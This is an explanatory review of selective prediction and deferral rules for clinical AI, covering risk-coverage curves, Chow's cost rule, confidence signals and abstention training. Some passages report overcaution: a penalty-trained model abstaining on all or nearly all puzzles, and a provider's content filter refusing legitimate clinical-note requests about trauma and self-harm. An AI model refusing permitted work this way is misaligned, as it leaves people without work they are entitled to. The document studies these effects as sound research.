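# When to accept a larger model's answer: selective prediction, learned deferral rules and their audit in clinical use

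## What a deferral rule decides and how it is scored

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning that deals with models that answer some cases and not others. An ordinary model answers every case, including the ones it gets wrong. A selective system adds a deferral rule, which for each case either accepts the answer for use without further checking or defers, handing the case to a named second decision-maker (another model or a person). A system can also abstain, giving no answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case.

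A systematic reviewer gathers the results of many randomised trials on one medical question. For each article, she needs to know whether an outcome, such as blood pressure, rose significantly under the treatment, fell significantly, or showed no significant difference. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a language model of 4 billion parameters to answer such questions and give a probability for each of the three answers. The model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions, so a reviewer who accepted every answer would copy about 89 mistakes into her summary. If she accepted only the 80% of answers in which the model was most confident, 2.6% of them would be wrong, or about 25 of 974. She would answer the remaining 244 questions by reading the articles herself, and the model got about 64 of those wrong.

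Chow studied the idea in 1957, long before language models, and his *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for rejecting a case when the true probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and asked which combinations of error rate and share of cases answered a learner can reach. They showed that even when a perfect classifier exists, some data would force a linear classifier that must never err to reject every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method that lets the user set an error rate in advance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee 2% error with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test images, counting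 an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. All this work either drops rejected cases or assigns them a fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) instead passes them to a particular decision-maker, who has her own knowledge and makes her own mistakes, and calls this learning to defer.

### Three arrangements

Li's model supplies both the answer and the confidence in it. Other systems use separate components for these, which changes the rule's purpose.

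In one arrangement, a large model, the generator, produces an answer and a smaller verifier judges whether to accept it. The large model still runs on every case, so the verifier reduces only the amount of human checking. The verifier need not be a language model. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes one made of fixed rules, which checks the diagnoses that a classifier proposes from orthopaedic notes. The rules defer a case if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, if the symptoms in the note do not support the diagnosis, or if a check on the note's language indicates high risk.

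In a cascade, the small model answers first and the rule decides whether to use a larger model's answer instead. People usually build cascades to avoid paying for the large model or sending it data. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) uses this design to classify clinical text, with BERT, a small language model, in front and a model of the GPT-5 family behind it. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write clinical notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Notes that still failed a set of checks after up to three rounds went to GPT-4.1, which happened 62 times. The checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large hosted model, and cost more than the writing, so using the small writer saved less money than it appears to. The choice can also come before any model answers. Yang, Shirkavand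 and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to read a question and choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system.

Deferral helps only when the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and it does harm when the reverse is true. A cascade therefore has to estimate how likely each model is to be right, whereas a verifier only estimates whether one answer is correct. The upper limit for any deferral rule is an oracle, a hypothetical rule that always picks the right model when one of them is right.

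The remaining arrangement passes the case to a clinician. The main example in *READY or Not*, by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is clinical audit. An AI agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. A policy then accepts the verdict or escalates it to a clinician. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* evaluates a similar design for advice on stopping medicines, in which GPT-4o's low-confidence cases would go to an expert reviewer. In a variant, clinicians decide every case and the system controls only whether they see the model's prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests this variant with 135 predictions about pneumonia,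 heart failure and chronic lung disease, 28 of which the system could withhold.

### Coverage, risk and two kinds of mistake

The same measures apply in all three arrangements. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. A rule accepts 700 of the answers, including 21 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 679 | 21 | 700 |
| Deferred | 221 | 79 | 300 |
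| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of all cases whose answers the rule accepts, here 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. Here it is 21 divided by 700, or 3%, compared with 10% for the model with no rule. In the notation of El-Yaniv and Wiener, the rule is a function *g* that equals 1 when it accepts case *x* and 0 when it does not. Coverage is then the expected value of *g*(*x*), and selective risk is the expected value of the loss times *g*(*x*), divided by coverage. Both are defined over the whole population of cases, which nobody observes, so we can only estimate them from a test set.

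An ideal rule would defer the 100 wrong answers and accept all the others. The 21 wrong answers that this rule accepted are false acceptances, and the 221 right answers it deferred are false rejections. False rejections are easy to forget because they harm nobody directly, but they take up reviewers' time. Someone must review all 300 deferred cases, since nobody yet knows which 79 are wrong, and nearly three in four reviews will confirm the model's answer.

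Checking the denominator is useful whenever a paper reports a false acceptance rate, because the same 21 answers are 3% of the answers the rule accepted, 2.1% of all cases and 21% of the model's errors.

A rule can also accept the right number of answers and still choose the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found this with one version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics questions. It chose to solve 82.4% of the questions itself and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices about whether to solve or defer were correct. A version they trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

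These counts are meaningful only if answers are judged right or wrong independently of the rule. Fatehi and colleagues report that their system ended with acceptable notes for 249 of 250 encounters, but "acceptable" means the notes passed the system's own verifier, and they state that they have not validated clinical correctness. The same verifier passed only 32.4% of the dataset's reference notes, mostly because the others did not meet its standard for completeness. The 99.6% acceptance rate therefore does not imply a selective risk of 0.4%, or any other value.

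### The curve behind a single threshold

Most rules rank answers by a confidence signal, a number meant to reflect how likely each answer is to be right, and accept those above a threshold. Choosing the threshold sets the coverage, for example at 70%. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's error rate on all answers.

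If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a signal that ranked them at random would give a risk-coverage curve that stays flat at 10%. With a perfect signal, the risk would stay at zero until all the correct answers had been accepted, at 90% coverage, and then rise to 10% at full coverage. Real signals fall between these extremes. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two signals on the same ImageNet classifier, counting only its top guess. At 60% coverage, 10% of the accepted answers were wrong with one signal and more than 20% with the other.

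The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In the example, a random ranking scores 0.10 and a perfect one about 0.005. Even a perfect ranking scores above zero because the errors are included at full coverage. The area depends on both how often the model is right and how well the signal sorts its answers, so comparing areas for models of different accuracy does not compare the signals alone. Selective risk is also unstable at low coverage, where a single confident mistake has a large effect. Li uses a generalised version, recommended by Traub and colleagues in 2024, that replaces selective risk with the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong (2.1% in the example).

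A clinic will run at only one threshold, so an average over all of them is of limited use to it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose the threshold: set a maximum risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. Models with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of clinician review to meet the same target. In the audit study by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when they worked alone. To qualify at a target of 76% for agent and clinician together, which is modest for clinical work, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

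Calibration, a separate property, means that stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, nine in ten of all answers given 90% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, then averages the gaps between each bin's average stated probability and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by its size. Li used 15 bins and measured 0.017, an average gap of 1.7 percentage points.

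Good calibration does not guarantee a useful rule. If the model in the example gave all 1,000 answers a probability of 90%, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from these probabilities which answers to check. A poorly calibrated signal can still give a useful rule. As Geifman and El-Yaniv note, a signal only has to rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct to produce a good risk-coverage curve. Its exact value matters when someone wants to weigh it against the consequences of accepting or deferring.

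### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one that somebody uses costs *E*, and a review costs *R* and always finds the truth. Accepting the answer then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. Deferring costs *R*, whatever the answer was. The cheaper choice is to accept when

(1 − *p*) × *E* ≤ *R*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*E*.

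Chow's rule accepts an answer only if its probability of being correct is at least 1 − *R*/*E*, where *R* is the cost of a review and *E* is the cost of an error. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, *R*/*E* is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. If an error costs five times as much, the threshold is 0.80. Review is only worthwhile if it costs less than an error. When there are only two possible answers, it must cost less than half as much as an error, because a random guess is right half the time (*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021).

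Whether the rule is worth using on the 1,000 answers depends on how bad an error is relative to a review, which the 3% selective risk does not measure. If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, accepting everything gives a loss of 5,000, in units of one review, and reviewing everything gives a loss of 1,000. The rule with 70% coverage accepts 21 wrong answers and sends 300 answers for review, so its loss is 21 × 50 + 300 = 1,350, which is worse than having no model and reviewing everything. If an error is only as bad as 20 reviews, the same rule has a loss of 720 and beats both alternatives. The rule and full review break even when an error is as bad as about 33 reviews.

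At the higher price, a selective risk of 2% would still not show that every accepted answer should have been accepted, because selective risk is an average and Chow's rule applies to each case. A batch of accepted answers with 2% errors overall may contain a group near the threshold with 6% errors, and that group should go to the reviewer.

One practical difficulty is setting the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to work with risk and coverage because meaningful costs are often hard to state, and they ask the reader to try putting a cost on an autopilot disengaging. Costs may also differ from case to case, since missing a kidney injury is a different mistake from raising a false alarm about one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formally allows the review cost to vary by case, but most work assumes it is constant.

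The other difficulty is that Chow assumed *p* was a true probability, whereas a model supplies only an estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. If the threshold is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. A model can therefore be badly calibrated over most of its range and still work, provided its estimates fall on the correct side of the threshold.

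### When the reviewer also errs

The derivation assumed that the reviewer is always right. If she is instead wrong on a given case with probability *q*, deferring has an expected loss of *R* + *q* × *E*, and the rule becomes to accept when *p* ≥ 1 − *q* − *R*/*E*. With *E* still 50 times *R*, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.93 if the reviewer errs on 5% of such cases, and to 0.68 if she errs on 30%.

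If *q* is the same for every case, only the threshold changes. Madras and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training: when the second decision-maker has constant loss, learning to defer reduces to the older problem of learning to reject. But real reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. Chow's original rule would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, however, the model should answer despite its low confidence, and it should defer more readily on illnesses the doctor knows well. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) state the general form in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. For each case, the best rule picks the available decision-maker with the lowest sum of expected loss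 from error and a penalty for consulting them.

In the example, the model got 79 of the 300 deferred cases wrong, so a reviewer improves on its answers only if she gets fewer than 79 wrong, or about 26%. This may be harder than her error rate on ordinary cases suggests, because a rule that works sends her the hard ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical models that read both images and text, argues from a study of clinicians that deferral moves errors elsewhere rather than removing them.

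A larger model is not a safer choice just because it is larger. Li tried passing the least confident answers of a sister model, which had the same design but more training data, to Gemma 4 31B, a general model with almost eight times as many parameters. At every deferral rate he tested, the pair had lower estimated accuracy than the small model alone. He gives no interval for the difference, so it may be small, but because of it he set the released model's deferral rate to zero. Sometimes the second decision-maker does not answer. In the study by Fatehi and colleagues, the content filter of GPT-4.1's provider rejected two conversations about trauma and self-harm, though the small model had written notes for both that passed the verifier on the first attempt.

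## Choosing a confidence signal, and how signals compare across tasks

Chow's rule requires an estimate of the probability that an answer is right, and a risk-coverage curve requires at least a ranking of the answers by confidence. There are several ways to get these, and the choice often depends on how much access one has to the model. A company that sells access to a model online may return only text, or text with probabilities for some of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model outputs. Someone who runs an open model can also inspect its internal activations or retrain it.

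### Probabilities the model already produces

A classifier that chooses from a fixed list gives each option a probability, and three signals follow from these numbers at no extra cost. The top-answer probability is the largest of them, and the margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. If option *k* has probability *p*ₖ, the entropy is

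*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option has an equal share. Low entropy therefore means high confidence.

With only two options, the top-answer probability, margin and entropy all put cases in the same order of confidence. With more, they can disagree. Suppose a model gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one patient, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The top-answer probability is the same for both patients. The margin, which is the gap between the top two diagnoses, indicates more confidence for the second patient (0.25 against 0.01). Entropy, which is lower when confidence is higher, indicates more confidence for the first (0.74 against 1.04, using natural logarithms), because the model has almost ruled out one diagnosis.

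A model that writes free text has no list of options. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sequence. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so people often use the average log-probability per token instead, or perplexity, which is computed from that average. They can also use the mean entropy over the tokens. All of these measures need only a single run of the model, but they measure how predictable the wording is. The probability of one diagnosis is therefore split between wordings such as "This is pneumonia" and "The patient has pneumonia".

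*OmniMed-Jev* shows that the answer a model scores highest can differ from the one it writes. It fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, to write answers to questions about images, then scored each permitted answer by the summed log-probability of its tokens. On 126 questions about the number of cells in a blood smear, the count the model wrote was exactly right 17 times, but the highest-scoring count was never right. A threshold on those scores would therefore have tested something other than the answer the model wrote.

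To address this, the same paper adds a component that directly assigns a probability to each permitted answer. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.08 for classifying images, from 0.30 to 0.01 for findings on chest radiographs, and from 0.13 to 0.09 for measurements such as how much blood the heart ejects per beat. Accuracy on these tasks barely changed. The output format may not explain all of the improvement, since the new version learned from 155,729 separate decisions and the text version from 23,558 whole answers. Shuffling the options also still changed which answer got the highest probability in 10% of the classification questions.

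Choosing a confidence signal for an agent, which takes many steps to finish a task, also means choosing which part of its output to measure. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step the agent writes out its reasoning and then picks an action. Qwen3-80B ran for 2,411 steps, and GPT-5.2 labelled 856 of them as mistakes, such as repeatedly going back to the same room.

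They scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets more confidence than a randomly chosen mistake (0.5 is chance). Mean token entropy scored 0.710 when computed over the action and 0.596 over the reasoning. Perplexity scored 0.684 and 0.616 respectively, and sequence probability 0.704 and 0.682. The agent can phrase its reasoning in many ways without changing what it does next, so uncertainty about that wording is a weaker sign of a mistake. These figures treat GPT-5.2's labels as correct, though some may be wrong.

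### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for a model whose probabilities are too extreme. A network first computes a raw score *z*ₖ for each option, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature, *T*, equals 1 in an ordinary model, and raising it pulls the probabilities closer together. To choose *T*, one finds the value that makes the true labels most probable on cases the model did not train on. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which score is largest, so each case keeps its top answer and accuracy stays the same.

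Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, applied temperature scaling to five networks that together classify images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The networks were badly overconfident on images with resolutions they had not trained on. The best temperature for these images was about 3, which turns a probability of 95% into 73%, and calibration error fell from 0.172 to about 0.04.

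AUROC stayed at 0.72 because, with two options, the scaling also keeps the cases in the same order. A threshold of 95% before scaling accepts exactly the same images as a threshold of 73% after it. But the scaled confidence roughly matches the probability of being correct, as Chow's rule requires. Scaling still requires labels from the new setting, which in this study came from 30% of the shifted test images.

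With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, even though it never changes the top answer in any case. Suppose one case has logits of 3, 2 and −5 and another has 3, 1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so a rule would accept the second case before the first. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so it would accept the first case before the second. Because the risk-coverage curve depends on this order, it should be redrawn after rescaling.

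### Confidence stated in words

Asking the model how sure it is, as a percentage or a phrase, works with any system that returns text and uses only a few extra tokens. The clinical audit agents that Chatrath and colleagues tested reported their confidence this way. But the percentage is itself generated text, and ordinary training does nothing to tie it to how often the model is right. Models also tend to favour a few round numbers, and if half the answers come with "95%", no threshold can separate them.

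*OmniMed-Jev* reviews measurements of medical models and concludes that the confidence they report is a poor indicator of whether they are right. It attributes this to training models to follow instructions and please human raters, which improves their answers but inflates their confidence. The paper also tried to obtain stated probabilities from its fine-tuned text model, but the model had learned to give only answers, and neither of two direct prompts produced a usable set of probabilities.

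A related signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true. Computing it requires a second short run of the model and access to token probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared P(True) with other signals on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered general-knowledge questions from memory. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better than the average log-probability did.

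### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency samples several answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence. It works well when answers are short and standard, like numbers or option letters, and badly when the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups those that mean the same thing, and the signal is the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about fever ten times, recommending paracetamol eight times and ibuprofen twice. Some of the eight answers call the drug acetaminophen, and no two of the ten are worded alike. The entropy over exact wordings is 2.30, the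 highest possible for ten answers, while the entropy over meanings is 0.50. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it needs several full answers and many comparisons for each question. It also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

On general knowledge questions, semantic entropy can be worth the extra computation because it withholds fewer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues compared signals at the same coverage, averaging over three models and three datasets. With the average log-probability, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.6% with semantic entropy.

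The gains were smaller in mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested how well different signals picked out the questions that Qwen3-4B could solve, using macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. With five answers, self-consistency scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.75. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which did not help here, probably because mathematical answers leave little room for paraphrase.

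A similar signal is agreement among the separately trained models in an ensemble. The five endoscopy networks were right on 85.2% of the quarter of images they were most confident about, while selecting images by a single network's own confidence gave 84.3%. That gain of 0.9 percentage points is small, given that it requires running five networks.

### A classifier trained on internal activations

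A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it works on an answer. To build one, a team collects the model's answers to a set of questions, records the activations, marks each answer as right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the mark. Running the trained probe takes almost no compute. A probe needs an open model and labelled answers from that same model, whereas a separate verifier can judge any model's answers from their text.

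In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accepted answers had an average error rate of 31.5% with a probe and 31.3% with semantic entropy at the same coverage. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer more accurately, error rates fell to 26.0% with the probe and 27.4% with semantic entropy.

The training made Llama-3.1-8B's own signals, including semantic entropy, considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on two of the three datasets. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it to the trained model. A team that updates its model but keeps its old confidence signal may get better answers but a worse ranking of which ones are likely to be right.

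Probes do worse when they have less text to work from. Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether a model could solve a question before it wrote an answer. Separate probes and small add-on modules scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on mathematics and between 0.51 and 0.56 on science. Training the whole model to do this raised the scores to 0.84 to 0.85 on mathematics and 0.66 to 0.67 on science.

### Training a model to say it does not know

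The easiest way to let a model abstain is to offer it the option. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with MedAbstain, a benchmark they built from two collections of medical exam questions. Each question comes in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the details needed to answer it. GPT-4.1-mini identified and removed those details.

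Adding the option made most models more uncertain and had a larger effect than removing the details. The researchers measured uncertainty by the length of a shortlist that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Some of the increase may have come simply from having one more option that could go on the shortlist. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often the models abstained.

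Annotators then read a sample of the questions with details missing and judged that abstaining was appropriate in 77.6% of them. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, from which Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining at random would have been appropriate 77.6% of the time, so the model's choices showed no skill. The sample may have been only 49 questions, with seven abstentions, five of them justified, since those counts fit all three percentages.

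*OmniMed-Jev* added "none" to every list of options at test time. Oddly, the model gave "none" a higher average probability when its decision was right (0.40) than when it was wrong (0.17), and the paper does not explain why. A rule that deferred whenever "none" had a high probability would have sent reviewers mostly correct answers.

Telling a model that mistakes will be penalized does not help much either. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always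 abstains scores zero. Newer models have replaced those tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The model earns +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong one. If it is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) on average, which beats abstaining when

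*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 10 gives 91%. This is Chow's rule again, with a loss of 1 for a review and 1 + *λ* for an error.

Qwen3-1.7B was first trained on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of them wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10, it at one stage abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles and started answering them again only after more training, so stopping at that stage would have meant discarding a model that later became good.

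The effect was milder on harder problems. When Qwen3.5-4B answered competition mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. The error rate among answered problems fell from 11.4% to 4.2%, so part of the reduction in wrong answers came from answering fewer problems. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried a single model given the penalty in its prompt, but it responded only weakly to the penalty, so each level of caution needs its own training run.

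The work of Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on whether such training improves abstention at all. They split the selective risk of a system into parts. If the original model has error rate *r*₀ and the system has coverage *c*, then

selective risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

*D* is the share of deferred answers that would have been wrong. *A* is the net number of answers that training corrected (those it corrected minus those it made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. In the earlier invented example, the 1,000 answers had an error rate of 10%, and the rule accepted 700 of them. There was no training, so *A* is zero. Of the 300 deferred answers, 79 were wrong, so *D* is 0.263. The formula gives 0.143 − 0.113 = 0.03, the same 3% as before.

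An analysis of TruthRL, which trains models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, found that 84.3% of the answers the trained models withheld would have been wrong. Using a semantic entropy threshold to decide when to abstain had reached 84.6% on the untrained models. The trained models had lower selective risk because they answered better, but they were no better at choosing when to abstain.

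This suggests training the model only for accuracy and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. With a probe as the signal, that approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons at equal coverage, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. On the other two models, the approach was slightly worse. A threshold is still more practical because anyone can change it after training. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed its coverage. The rewards implied thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, yet coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

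Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired output, can also damage the ability it is meant to assess. Yang and colleagues trained models to reply with only a label for whether they could solve a question. Averaged over six models, performance fell to 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science. Writing a rationale before the label prevented most of this loss, and reinforcement learning left performance intact.

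### Results by task

In an influential 2022 comparison, Varshney and colleagues tested the language models of the time on 17 datasets and found that none of the more elaborate signals consistently and considerably beat the top-answer probability. Their tasks mostly asked a model to choose from a short list. Later work on free text has found signals, such as semantic entropy, that clearly beat plain token probabilities, but no one signal is best everywhere. Even within Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the best signal depended on the model and the dataset.

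The table gives results for different kinds of task. The clinical text results come from reports of randomised trials, which are tidier than patients' notes.

| Task | Model and signal | Data | Coverage | Selective risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 78% | 18.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| General questions | Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy | PopQA | 20% | 28.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
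| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-4B, trained abstention | MATH, harder levels | 66% | 4.2% | Mohamadi and colleagues |
| Medical questions | Language model with an option to abstain | Exam questions with details removed | 86% | 79% should have been withheld | Machcha and colleagues |
| Clinical text | 4-billion-parameter model, its own probabilities | 1,218 questions on trial reports | 80% | 2.6% | Li |
| Medical images | Five networks, entropy | Digestive tract, familiar resolutions | 25% | 0% | Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues |
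| Medical images | Five networks, entropy | Digestive tract, new resolutions | 25% | 14.8% | Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues |
| Medical images | Five networks, entropy | Digestive tract, new resolutions | 50% | 22.5% | Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues |
| Agent steps | Qwen3-80B, no deferral | ALFWorld | 100% | 35.5% | Piatrashyn and colleagues |

The figure for medical questions is calculated from the annotators' percentages. It is the share of answered questions on which the annotators would have abstained, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense.

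The rows can't be used to rank the signals, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the systems ran at different levels of coverage. They do show that a result on one dataset is a poor guide to results on another. The same model with the same signal was wrong on 19% of accepted answers when it answered most of TriviaQA, and on 28% when it answered only a fifth of PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. The endoscopy system's error rate rose from zero to 15% at the same coverage when the test images changed. The system had also trained on fewer images (837) for the harder test, so resolution may not explain the whole difference.

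Agents need to complete whole tasks, so Piatrashyn and colleagues judged deferral by task success. Their agents passed about 15% of steps to a larger model. In MiniGrid, a simulation of moving through simple rooms, Qwen3-80B alone completed 85.5% of tasks. This rose to 95.0% when GPT-5.2 took the steps where Qwen3-80B was least certain, as measured by perplexity, and to 93.0% when GPT-5.2 took randomly chosen steps. Most of the gain therefore came from having a better model take some of the steps. The confidence signal added two points, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 200 tasks.

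### What accuracy hides

In the endoscopy results, accuracy was higher among the images the system was most confident about, but it still missed many of the abnormal ones. On the 5,909 images with new resolutions, accuracy was 0.683 over all images and 0.852 over the most confident 25%. Among that 25%, sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that the system recognises as abnormal) was only 0.611, so it missed nearly four in ten abnormal images. Specificity (the share of normal images it recognises as normal) was 0.985.

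These rates give approximate counts. Of the 1,477 images the system accepted, about 525 were abnormal. It called about 204 of these normal and about 14 of the normal images abnormal, so more than nine in ten of its errors were missed abnormalities. Its confident answers were wrong about 4% of the time when it called an image abnormal and about 18% of the time when it called one normal.

Accuracy rose because the system accepted many normal images and classified nearly all of them correctly. Sensitivity also improved from its value over all images, which the paper gives as both 0.417 and 0.461, but it remained too low for screening. Nobody reviews accepted images, so the abnormal ones that the system missed would go unnoticed.

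Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues recommend using images from the site where the system will run to choose a coverage that keeps sensitivity above a set minimum. A clinic could also set a stricter threshold for "normal" than for "abnormal", or send every "normal" to a reader. A single entropy threshold cannot do either, because entropy doesn't depend on which of the two answers the model favors. Overall accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one group of patients.

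### Flaws in the summary scores

Researchers often summarise a system with one number, but each of the usual numbers leaves something out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model looks far better if we count wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but far worse if we count right answers (4.95% against 72%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

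Expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across all cases, so a large gap at a confidence level with few cases barely affects it. On images at familiar resolutions, the endoscopy system had a low error of 0.015, but its worst bin was off by 0.22. That bin held few images, so the 0.22 is unreliable, though a threshold could easily fall there. Expected calibration error also does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

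AUROC measures how well a confidence signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how many answers are wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy often lowered AUROC but still improved the risk-coverage curve, because the models made fewer mistakes. Choosing between those models by AUROC alone would sometimes have meant picking the one with more errors among its accepted answers.

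The area under the risk-coverage curve has the opposite problem, because it mixes ranking with accuracy. On findings in chest radiographs, *OmniMed-Jev* reports that its new component cut the area from 0.247 to 0.013. But the top answer was right 93.5% of the time with the new component and 51.7% of the time with the reconstructed text probabilities. If the new component's confidence had been random, the area would still have fallen to about 0.065, its error rate, or a quarter of the old figure. On the paper's measure of how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, the text version did better, at 0.078 against 0.010. That measure's maximum depends on accuracy, but the text version also came closer to its maximum.

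The area also weights errors very unevenly, because a single mistake changes selective risk much more at low coverage. Among 1,000 answers ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 0.0075 to the area, nearly eleven times the roughly 0.0007 added by an error in 500th place. This difference in weight doesn't reflect practical harm, since somebody may use either wrong answer.

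The generalised risk-coverage area, which Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects this by measuring accepted errors as a share of all cases. Each error counts in proportion to the range of thresholds at which the rule would accept it. The error ranked first adds 0.001, twice as much as the 0.0005 added by the one ranked 500th. The area can be read as the average share of cases with an undetected error, if every level of coverage is equally likely.

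When each answer is simply right or wrong, the generalised area depends on just two quantities, the model's error rate *e* and its AUROC:

area = *e*²/2 + *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − AUROC).

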